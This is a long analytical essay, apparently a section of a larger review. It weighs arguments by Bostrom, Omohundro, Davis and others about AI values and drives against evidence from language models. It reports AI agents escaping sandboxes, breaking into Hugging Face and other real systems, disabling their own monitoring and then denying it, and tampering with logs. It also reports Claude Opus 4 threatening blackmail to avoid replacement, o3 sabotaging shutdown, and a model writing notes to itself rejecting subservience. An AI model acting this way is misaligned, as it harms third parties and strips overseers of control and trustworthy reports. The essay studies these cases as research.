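Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who helped design the Winograd challenge, thought Bostrom had it backwards in treating ethics as harder for a computer than the rest of intelligence. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) compared Bostrom's remarks about memory locations to 1960s arguments that a computer could never be intelligent because it only manipulates registers. Bostrom assumed that somebody would solve computer vision and everything else intelligence requires, and Davis saw no reason to make an exception for ethics.

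Davis predicted that understanding present-day human ethics would be "one of the easier problems facing AI". He argued that a machine would need that understanding anyway for other tasks, such as following a story, which requires knowing why one character resents another. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be a master manipulator, and Davis pointed out that a manipulator who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage.

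Davis also wrote that if an AI can understand human morality, it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. He suggested choosing a group of admirable people, all dead so that the AI couldn't influence their opinions, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The AI would already have read their biographies. Davis admitted that this would require an AI with very powerful understanding, but said that every solution Bostrom offered would too.

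Members of the reading group saw problems with the proposal. One suggested that an AI told to obey the people described in certain books might rewrite the books. Another thought a future civilisation would face moral questions those people had never considered. Both objections are about using understanding as a goal, and neither challenges Davis's prediction that understanding would be easy.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, made the stronger claim that a machine can't become powerful without understanding human intentions. Bostrom and others had imagined a machine that is told to make people happy and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore replied that a machine so confused about what people mean would be equally confused about electricity and weapons, and so could never become powerful. He concluded, "Dumb AIs, in other words, are not an existential threat."

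Loosemore developed the point in an online discussion, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel reproduces in an article for the IEET, an emerging-technology think tank. Loosemore imagined an AI that writes a sonnet when someone asks it to put a red block on a green one. It admits that sonnets have nothing to do with blocks, but explains that its planning module chose the sonnet. Nobody would regard such a machine as intelligent. He thought the same of the dopamine machine, since it would also carry out a plan that it knew contradicted everything the instruction meant. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* calls this whole class of scenarios logically incoherent. The forum version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, predicts that such a machine would probably notice the incoherence and modify itself to be more stable and safer.

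Bensinger's essay was partly a reply to Loosemore. He agreed that a superintelligence would understand the instruction, perhaps better than the person who gave it, but argued that this understanding is part of the machine's picture of the world and separate from its goals. The machine with the sonnet would indeed get nowhere, because it fails at its own task, but a machine whose actual goal is to cause as much dopamine release as possible would not fail in that way. It could also stack blocks perfectly for years if that kept its programmers from switching it off.

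Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, raised the more basic question of whether human values are harder to teach an AI than other concepts are. No short definition captures human values, but the same is true of nearly any interesting concept, so anyone who thinks values are a special problem has to show that teaching them is difficult in some way beyond the general difficulty of building AI. Language models allow a direct test, because developers teach them about cruelty in the same way that they teach them about cups.

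### Moral judgement in language models

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) introduced an early test called ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples. In one part, the narrator of a short everyday scenario describes doing something, and the model has to classify the action as clearly wrong or not. After seeing a few examples, GPT-3 got 73 percent right on the ordinary set and 66 percent on a set chosen to be harder. Guessing would score 50 percent. A smaller model trained on thousands of such scenarios got 90 percent on the ordinary set but only 63 percent on the harder one, so it had probably learned some shortcuts.

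Models' moral judgments soon came much closer to people's. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Danica Dillion and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 rate the morality of actions in 464 scenarios. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Some of the scenarios came from published studies, so they may have been in the model's training data.

Dillion and colleagues then compared GPT-4o with a professional ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025) used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his advice column in *The New York Times*. GPT-4o wrote its own advice on each dilemma, and 900 Americans rated advice from both. On average, they rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

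Readers' ratings measure how good advice seems, and fluent, considerate prose can make mediocre advice seem wise, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4o knows more ethics than Appiah. But Davis predicted only that machines would understand ethics as contemporary people do, and the approval of contemporary readers is fairly good evidence that GPT-4o does.

Other tests have found weaknesses. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with American participants in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025). When they had to choose between following a moral rule and producing a better outcome, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might say no when asked whether to report a friend's theft, and also when asked whether to keep quiet about it. People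 didn't show this bias towards "no". It seemed to come from post-training, because comparable models without that training lacked it.

Models also tend to agree with whoever is asking. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, presented moral conflicts as requests for advice from each party in turn. Across 11 models, the model told both parties they were in the right in 48 percent of cases. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, graded the reasoning as well as the verdict, using 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 expert-written criteria. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it did.

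These failures matter to anyone who takes a chatbot's advice in a quarrel, but they are very different from the dopamine drip. A model that sides with whichever party is asking can evidently see the case for both, since it argues each one. It lacks a commitment to giving the same verdict regardless of who asks. That looks more like a failure to act on moral understanding than a gap in it. The *MoReBench* result does suggest that moral reasoning is a partly separate skill, which need not improve whenever a model gets better at mathematics.

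By 2023, models could judge ordinary moral questions roughly as well as ordinary people, though less consistently. That year, people began arguing about whether this should change anyone's views.

### The argument over GPT-4

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett's post of October 2023, separates three problems that are easy to confuse. An AI might fail to *understand* human values. People might fail to *specify* those values in a form that a machine could use as its goal. Or the AI might not *care* about them, however well anyone specified them. Barnett's argument was about specifying:

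1. To specify human values, people need something that can say how good or bad any outcome is.
2. Writers at MIRI had said this would be hard to produce because human values are so complex.
3. GPT-4 can say how good or bad an outcome is, nearly as reliably as an ordinary person.
4. It gives its judgement openly when someone asks, so people can use it, for example as part of another AI system.
5. So specifying human values is easier than MIRI had said, and MIRI should be somewhat more optimistic.

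Barnett's evidence for step 2 included a story by Yudkowsky about a machine that grants wishes. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the machine could grant this wish but leave her dead or injured. Barnett also quoted a 2017 talk by Soares about Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett answered that GPT-4 would not make mistakes of this kind.

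He also said explicitly that he was not claiming either that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people or that GPT-4 cares about human values.

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered instead because whatever people want to put into an AI's preferences has to get there intact, and a complicated thing is harder to transfer than a simple one. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but was never held back by a lack of good ones.

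Soares had made a similar point. He recalled people arguing that an AI could of course read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care. His 2015 report supports this account. It says that a system clever enough to see what people intended need not act on it, just as people who learn that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception. But it also says that specifying values by hand is "difficult if not impossible", and most of its examples are goals that leave something out. Soares and his colleagues had evidently worried both about specifying values and about making an AI care about them, as Barnett said.

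Bensinger explained why he expected caring to be harder than understanding. Reality "bites back" when a machine has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but a machine with bad values can predict the economy or the stars just as well as one with good values. He illustrated this with an AI that is supposed to fill the universe with diamond:

- Suppose it really wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes it will get to do so if it behaves as its programmers wish. It will do as well in training as an AI that wants diamond.
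- Getting better at one video game tends to make it better at others, but doesn't make it want diamond more.
- If it acquires half of the goal, such as a liking for carbon, nothing pushes it to acquire the rest.

A critic replied that training corrects whatever the developers choose to penalise. If they penalise cruel answers as well as false ones, training corrects cruelty just as much as error. It will penalise a model that refuses to lie even to a murderer asking where a victim is hiding, until the model learns the exception. This is right about the situations that training covers. It doesn't rule out Bensinger's first case, in which a model behaves well throughout training for the wrong reason, or help in situations that no one thought to include.

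Barnett complained that Yudkowsky had rebutted a claim he never made. He accepted another reader's summary of his point, which was that a goal can now be specified very briefly because a program can query GPT-4 about what is good. A sceptic replied that a program could just as well phone a random stranger. Barnett's defenders thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can process all the relevant information and respond as often as the program needs.

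A year later, Barnett wrote that careless phrasing had made his post easy to misread, and he restated the argument without the history. He said that around 2015, many people interested in AI safety had imagined an AI that pursues a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant. One reader who reviewed the dispute thought that nearly everyone had changed their mind since 2007 and that some had forgotten doing so.

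Much of the argument was about who had said what. The most useful comment on whether moral understanding would come before the power to resist correction pointed out that everyone agreed a superintelligence would understand people, but disagreed about what earlier AIs would understand. A superintelligence's understanding can't help people who must set its goals before it exists, whereas a weaker AI with the same understanding might. Yudkowsky could therefore have always expected a superintelligence to understand people, as he says, and still have expected that understanding to come too late to help.

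Bensinger denied that Yudkowsky would have been much relieved in 2008 to hear how early AI language ability would come. He asked how, concretely, early language ability would help. The commenter suggested making AI systems reason in written language so that people can read their reasoning. Bensinger doubted that a few such ideas solved a major part of the problem.

### What Bostrom expected

The same question came up about Bostrom in late 2025, when John David Pressman published a long post on the ways AI could go wrong. He wrote that, contrary to Bostrom, AI systems will probably understand the goals people give them before they become superintelligent. He quoted a passage in which Bostrom imagines a reader protesting that a superintelligence would surely know what its makers meant. Bostrom answers that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but that its goal is to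 make people happy, not to do what they meant.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that in the quotation Bostrom says the AI *does* understand. Pressman answered that the passage describes what the AI understands once it is superintelligent, long after programmers have written its goal. Bostrom expected that goal to be wrong by default. Pressman reasoned that if the programmers had had an AI that understood happiness and still accepted correction, they would have used its understanding to get the goal right, so Bostrom must have expected no such AI to exist in time.

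Another participant pointed out a gap in this argument. Bostrom could have expected an AI of roughly human intelligence to understand happiness perfectly well and still have thought that nobody would know how to access that understanding and make it the AI's goal. People understand happiness too, but that doesn't mean a programmer knows how to specify it in code.

Habryka was right about the sentence Pressman quoted, though Pressman was probably right about the book. The passage on value loading would have supported him much better, because Bostrom says outright there that an unintelligent agent might be unable to represent human values. Pressman's conclusion was modest. He rejected the idea that AI systems will have good goals by default, and warned that simply training one to please a language model judge would certainly go badly. He thought the problem had gone from one that nobody knew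 how to approach, even in principle, to one that was "merely tricky".

### From understanding to following

Davis was right that moral understanding would come fairly easily. He also claimed that getting an AI to follow morality would then present no technical difficulty, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Some of it favours him. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method much like his committee of admirable people, with written principles in place of biographies:

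1. The model answers a request that invites a harmful reply.
2. It criticises its own answer in the light of one of the principles.
3. It rewrites the answer, and developers train it on the improved version.
4. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits the principles.
5. Further training rewards answers of the kind it picked.

The resulting model gave fewer harmful answers, even though its training used no human labels of harmful answers. The method works only because the model already understands principles written in ordinary language. To that extent, Davis was right that understanding principles makes them easier to follow.

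Evidence against his claim came from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for which Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues took GPT-4o, which normally gives helpful and harmless answers, and trained it further on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples contained no discussion of ethics or of how an AI should treat people.

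Betley and colleagues then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20 percent of its answers as misaligned. The model said that AI should enslave humanity, praised notorious tyrants and gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 percent, so the 20 percent figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

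A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did one trained on the same insecure code as in the main experiment when the user had said it was for a computer security class. Since the insecure code was identical, the damage must have come from what supplying it implied about the assistant. In the main experiment, it implied that the assistant was deceiving someone who trusted it, and the model seems to have learned to act like a character who would do that.

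Later work supported this explanation. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect in up to 40 percent of answers by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. Researchers at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that such training strengthened a pattern of activity inside the model associated with immoral characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

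Nothing suggests that the model had lost its understanding of right and wrong. It could hardly have given harmful answers so often, such as recommending that AI enslave people, without some representation of harm. Training on 6,000 examples about code was enough to change what the model did with that understanding. So Davis was wrong that there is no technical difficulty in getting a model that understands morality to follow it, at least if the model has to keep following it after further training.

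The results don't fit Bensinger's picture neatly either. He expected that acquiring half of a set of values would create no pressure towards the other half. In these models, learning one bad habit led to others, and a small amount of good training reversed them together. This is probably because the models learn from text about people, and someone who cheats a customer in one story often behaves badly in other ways too. Goertzel made a related prediction in his IEET article, arguing that it would be simpler for a machine with limited computing power to adopt human values than to pretend to, just as it is simpler to tell the truth than to keep up a web of lies. Emergent misalignment suggests that a model's values are linked, and that they can therefore all go wrong at once.

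### How the order came out

The claim that moral understanding comes only with the power to resist correction has failed. In March 2023, GPT-4 understood most moral questions as well as an ordinary person, and more than three and a half years later developers still retrain, restrict and withdraw their models when they choose to. Some models have acted to preserve the values that training gave them, but none has had the power to stop a developer determined to change those values.

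A seed AI was expected to have a goal from the start and acquire its concepts while pursuing it. Language models instead learn a great deal about happiness, cruelty and fairness in pretraining, before developers train them to behave in a particular way. Post-training resembles Bostrom's motivational scaffolding, except that the model has no earlier plan for the world that it might try to protect. Models also can't easily rewrite their own weights, so learning about morality didn't give them control over their own goals.

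Bensinger's expectation about programming was more accurate than it looks, because programming and moral judgement have turned out to be separate skills. A model can be excellent at one and unreliable at the other. But he expected programming skill to come first and set off rapid self-improvement, whereas models could discuss ethics sensibly before they could do a programmer's job. If his standard was perfect knowledge of what humanity would want after long reflection, no machine has met it, so the claim in that form is untested.

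Loosemore's claim has been only partly tested. The most capable models understand people's intentions well, as he predicted, but they learned this understanding and their other capabilities from the same text, so this doesn't show that a machine would need one to have the other. Experiments on emergent misalignment don't support his stronger prediction, that a machine would correct itself if it noticed a conflict between its goals and human intentions. The models in those experiments could have represented the conflict, but they kept giving harmful answers until someone retrained them.

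Nobody yet knows whether developers can use this period to give a far more capable system goals that stay good. They would have to show that a model still behaves well in situations its training never covered, including ones where it could get away with behaving badly. Conversation can't establish that, because a model that merely understood what people wanted to hear would give the same answers.

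## The claim that capable systems pursue goals and protect themselves

How a model behaves when it could get away with behaving badly depends on its goals, if it has any. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

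This is a consequence claim. Once a machine is capable enough, self-protection is supposed to follow, whatever its makers built it to do.

### A chess robot that resists unplugging

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, describes a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. Omohundro predicted that such a robot would try to stop people from turning it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The argument runs roughly like this:

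1. The robot chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most wins.
2. If someone unplugs it, it will win no more games, so it acts to prevent that.
3. If someone changes its goal to playing checkers, it will win fewer games of chess, so it protects its goal.
4. More computing power and energy would help it win more games, so it acquires them. Nothing in its goal tells it to avoid hurting people on the way.

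Step 2 depends on some simple arithmetic. Suppose the robot expects to win $N$ more games if it keeps running, there is a probability $p$ that someone will unplug it first, and preventing this would take up the time of $c$ wins. If it does nothing, it can expect $(1-p)N$ wins. If it resists, it can expect $N-c$. Resisting is therefore better whenever

$$pN > c$$

The further the robot's goal extends into the future, the more reason it has to resist being unplugged. If it would otherwise win 10,000 more games and faces a 1 percent risk of being unplugged, it should resist if doing so means giving up fewer than 100 wins. If its goal covers only the current game, it has at most one win to lose, so the same risk amounts to an expected loss of at most a hundredth of a win.

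Omohundro thought self-improvement would push almost every system towards this kind of calculation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling in circles and paying for each trip. A machine that can examine its own workings would find and remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem from economics, an agent without them behaves as if it scores every outcome and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average score. Omohundro also doubted that people could forbid a machine to improve itself, because it would treat any barrier as a problem to solve.

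*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave a more cautious version, the instrumental convergence thesis. An *instrumental goal*, such as staying switched on, is one an agent pursues because it helps with almost any other goal. Bostrom wrote that "many" intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals, and tied self-preservation to goals that extend some way into the future. He added that a program able to copy itself might have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as some copy kept its goal.

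He also disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

### The premise about goals

Neither argument shows that a capable machine will have a goal. Omohundro assumed a goal by defining an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal through its actions. He said it made no difference whether engineers built it from neural networks or theorem provers. The assumption is clearest in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he restated the drives one at a time and began each with "If your goal is to play good chess".

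The premise has four parts: the system has a goal about the world, it keeps the same goal from one occasion to the next, it predicts how its actions will affect that goal, and the actions it considers include ones like stopping a person from unplugging it. Deep Blue considered only positions on a chessboard, so it had none of the drives that Omohundro attributed to his chess robot, even though it beat the world champion.

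A defender could say that Deep Blue was not advanced enough, but Omohundro told the conference that his argument covered all the systems discussed there, provided they became powerful enough. Responsible Intelligent Systems' blog post *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) objected to this step of treating existing AI as goal-seeking.

The argument about travelling in circles doesn't supply the missing premise either. The traveller is worse off only because she cares where she ends up and wants to keep her money. A program that recommends Memphis on Monday and Chicago on Tuesday has lost nothing by its own standards unless it already had preferences about how things turn out.

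### Any goal with any intelligence

Bostrom's paper also denies that intelligence and goals are coupled. Its *orthogonality thesis* holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence alone therefore wouldn't make a system kind or cruel. A superintelligence might, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

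Bostrom held both the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence, which people sometimes treat as opposites. He thought final goals can vary freely, while the means of reaching them tend to be the same. A machine that counts grains of sand and one that calculates digits of pi would both benefit from more computers.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Bostrom noted that it doesn't make any particular combination easy to build. Language models offer some support for the thesis. Training GPT-4o on insecure code led it to recommend enslaving humanity but did not make it more intelligent.

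Bostrom remarked in passing that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values and dispositions. This prediction has held up less well, since the reverse is true for language models. Pretraining gives them much of the manner and moral judgement of the people whose writing they learn from, and developers have no reliable way to give a model a single goal that governs everything it does.

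### The machine that was to prove the Riemann hypothesis

A well-known illustration of instrumental goals, usually credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, shows how a seemingly harmless goal can lead to dangerous means. *Instrumental convergence* (2020) describes a computer whose only goal is to solve a mathematical problem like the Riemann hypothesis. It might try to turn the whole Earth into one giant computer to improve its chances.

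In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude showed no tendency to seize resources. This counts against any direct link between that tendency and the ability to do mathematics at that level.

Minsky's thought experiment was about a machine with one goal and no limits on how to pursue it. Anthropic trains Claude to do many kinds of work for many people, and to stop when the work is done. Claude was therefore never such a machine, and what it did can't show how one would behave. The story also depends on the computer lacking the resources to finish. A single-minded machine that could find the proof on its existing chips would gain little by seizing more, and would risk provoking people into switching it off.

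Omohundro's defenders also reply that he said the drives would be present *unless explicitly counteracted*, and developers put a lot of effort into counteracting them. On this view, training may have suppressed some tendency in Claude to grab resources. The best way to check is to look at models before developers train them to behave.

### Tools and agents

Before deep learning, some people suspected that a machine could be very capable without acting on the world. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique on LessWrong of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that its researchers had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

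Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does nothing to make the driver take it. He thought a far more capable AI could work the same way. A tool and an agent might do the same calculation to find the best action. The agent would then carry it out, while the tool would explain it to a person, along with the likely results and the alternatives.

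Yudkowsky argued in a reply the next month that anyone can look over a route on a map, but a plan from a much cleverer planner might have more consequences than a person could read through. The tool would have to pick out the consequences people would object to, which would require much of the knowledge of human values that a safe agent needs. Language models have since acquired a good deal of that knowledge, so the objection is weaker than it was in 2012, though a model and its user could still both miss an objectionable consequence.

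A base model is even less like an agent than Karnofsky's tool, because it doesn't look for the best action. It will continue a speech in which a robot begs for its life as readily as a manual on switching robots off. Pretraining gives it no practice at steering events, because the text it learns from is already written and nothing the network does can change which word comes next.

Base models are also capable. GPT-4's base model did about as well as the finished version on multiple-choice exam questions, before anyone had trained it to accept being switched off. So a model can have a great deal of knowledge and reasoning ability without showing any sign of Omohundro's drives, even without training to counteract them.

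Base models don't settle the question for agents, however, because they are bad at long tasks and tend to drift into some other kind of text. Karnofsky was right that a machine could answer hard questions without being an agent, but people also wanted machines that would carry out tasks. Developers therefore turned models into agents and rewarded them for completing tasks, which is much closer to giving them the goals that Omohundro had assumed.

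Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025) building systems designed to understand the world rather than pursue goals in it, and using them to monitor agents. According to Fortune (2025), these systems would give the probability that an answer is correct instead of a definite answer. The proposal resembles Karnofsky's earlier idea of tool AI.

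### What happened when models learned to keep going

The OpenAI model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 could work by itself for very long periods, but it caused trouble on other tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, a sealed-off computer for running a model's commands, while the new model often kept trying.

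In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but the task's instructions said to post them on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way past its restrictions, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI suspended access to the model, retrained it and added monitoring before letting staff use it again. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that the training led directly to this behaviour, because OpenAI had taught the model not to give up and the model applied this to its restrictions as well.

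A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they got online, left messages for one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of this to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they carried on for days because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them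 nothing.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the case over six days at OpenAI's offices (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt says about 1,200 agents took part. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

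Claude models also broke into real systems. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, each involving a different Claude model. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve hidden text from a target computer. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet.

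- *Claude Mythos 5* uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, and went ahead.
- *An internal research model* broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised that the system was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on.
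- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* tried to abandon its exercise, found no way to do so, and then broke into outside systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) had described the first three incidents. Anthropic thought then that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had decided that this explanation relied too much on what the models wrote about themselves. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but it behaved much the same when Anthropic edited the record to make this less believable. It stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unmistakable.

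Anthropic faulted the models for recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, and for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

### Nineteen published cases

OpenAI began publishing shorter reports on misbehaving agents in September. By mid-October there were 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. Another used a stranger's cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed. Both agents asked in their written reasoning whether what they were doing was ethical, then went ahead.

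Two cases from October come closest to an agent resisting control. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages during a search, and treated this as a reason to silence the alerts too. The other agent was moving a program to a new system and removed its monitor so that the result would match a reference version. It then told the user it had not removed anything. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

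Forlini (2026) reports in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that an unreleased model left notes for its future self 27 times during training. The notes said that it did not answer to corporations or governments and should "feel no obligation to be subservient."

### Self-preservation, persistence or imitation

These cases could show systems protecting themselves, persisting too long at a task, or imitating text they were trained on. Each explanation predicts different behavior. A system that protects itself should do so even when this doesn't help with its task. Over-persistence should be worst when the task is impossible, and should stop when the task ends. Imitation should appear when the situation resembles a story that is common in the training text.

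Most of the incidents look like persistence at a task. The OpenAI agents concentrated on tasks that no model had solved. Mythos 5 looked for money, which Omohundro counts as a resource, but only to pay for a phone number it needed for the next step. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit, which a self-protecting system would be unlikely to do. The agent that removed its monitor seems to have done so because it matched a reference program too closely, though this doesn't explain why it later denied removing the monitor.

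Training plausibly explains the persistence. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, and if the scoring program misses a model's cheating, training reinforces it. Forlini reports that Bengio thinks this happened with OpenAI's agents. In its own review, OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the system had become more common during one training run, and that the training had reinforced them.

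Anthropic tested this explanation with a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Claude Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a version that Anthropic had trained to cheat did so in 38 percent of runs. The two versions presumably had very similar abilities, so the difference must come mostly from what the training rewarded.

The comparison between older and newer models supports the same conclusion. In another set of simulations, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its sandbox in 59 percent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. If these tendencies grew with ability, the later models should have tried more often. Anthropic warns that models may behave differently when they suspect they are in a simulation, so the real rates could be higher.

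The clearest evidence of self-preservation comes from staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 invented emails saying that engineers would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The scenario left the model little choice but to accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair. Even when the emails said that the new model shared its values, Claude Opus 4 made the threat in 84 percent of runs.

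Omohundro's argument doesn't explain very well why Claude made the threat even when its replacement had the same values and more ability. Such a replacement would serve those values better, so an agent that wanted to survive only for their sake should have accepted being replaced. Claude made the threat more often when the replacement had different values, which does fit the argument. Protecting a goal may therefore explain some of the behaviour, but most of it seems to need another explanation.

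In Observatorio Global UDLAP's *AI can lie, hack and blackmail*, Bengio suggests that models pick up self-preservation by imitating people during pretraining. Human writing is full of characters who fight for their lives, many of them robots. Bostrom similarly thought a machine copied from a human brain might inherit that person's motives, in which case it could protect itself without first reasoning that survival would help it achieve its goals. A language model copies human writing rather than a brain, but it may inherit motives in a looser way.

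OpenAI's 27 notes probably belong here too. People post very similar instructions online to get chatbots to ignore their rules, so the model may have been reproducing a kind of text that was common in its training data. The notes could still do harm, because a later copy of the model could read and follow them.

Another staged test fits persistence at a task better than self-preservation. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. An instruction would be unlikely to make so much difference to a system determined to survive, but it could easily change what a model treated as its task.

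### How much of Omohundro's argument survives

The claim that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have these drives has failed, because base models became very capable without them. A defender can say that "sufficiently advanced" meant more advanced than any model so far, but then the claim is untested and predicts nothing about the systems people have built.

The mechanism has held in a changed form. Agents trained to finish long tasks seek access, passwords and money as means to an end, and they treat barriers as problems to solve, which is almost the wording Omohundro used in 2008. This behavior comes from how developers trained them, not from intelligence alone. It is also fairly easy to counteract. OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

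The best evidence for Omohundro's claim is probably the behaviour OpenAI noticed in some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. These agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the whole group. That is an instrumental goal in Bostrom's sense, since it would help with almost anything the group did next. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". They were running under much the same conditions, so the behaviour was a tendency rather than something every capable system does.

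The prediction of a single-minded maximiser remains untested because nobody has built one. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of a METR report, says that METR found no long-term power-seeking goals at any of the companies it examined, though METR warned of gaps in the monitoring. Those findings came before the summer's incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked AI companies to let outsiders investigate the "motives" behind such cases.

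An agent can be dangerous without a survival drive. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Globaia quotes her as saying that it felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover" and that she worried later agents might hide their tracks, which these agents had hardly tried to do. If agents trying only to pass a test can take over part of a company's computers, then until the task ends, people who need to switch them off may meet much the same resistance that Omohundro predicted.

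## How closely abilities go together in measured models

A single system can refute a claim that one ability requires another, as Deep Blue did for chess, but it can't show how closely abilities go together in general. Researchers measure that by giving many models the same tests, and models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of tests rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The correlation was almost as high between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

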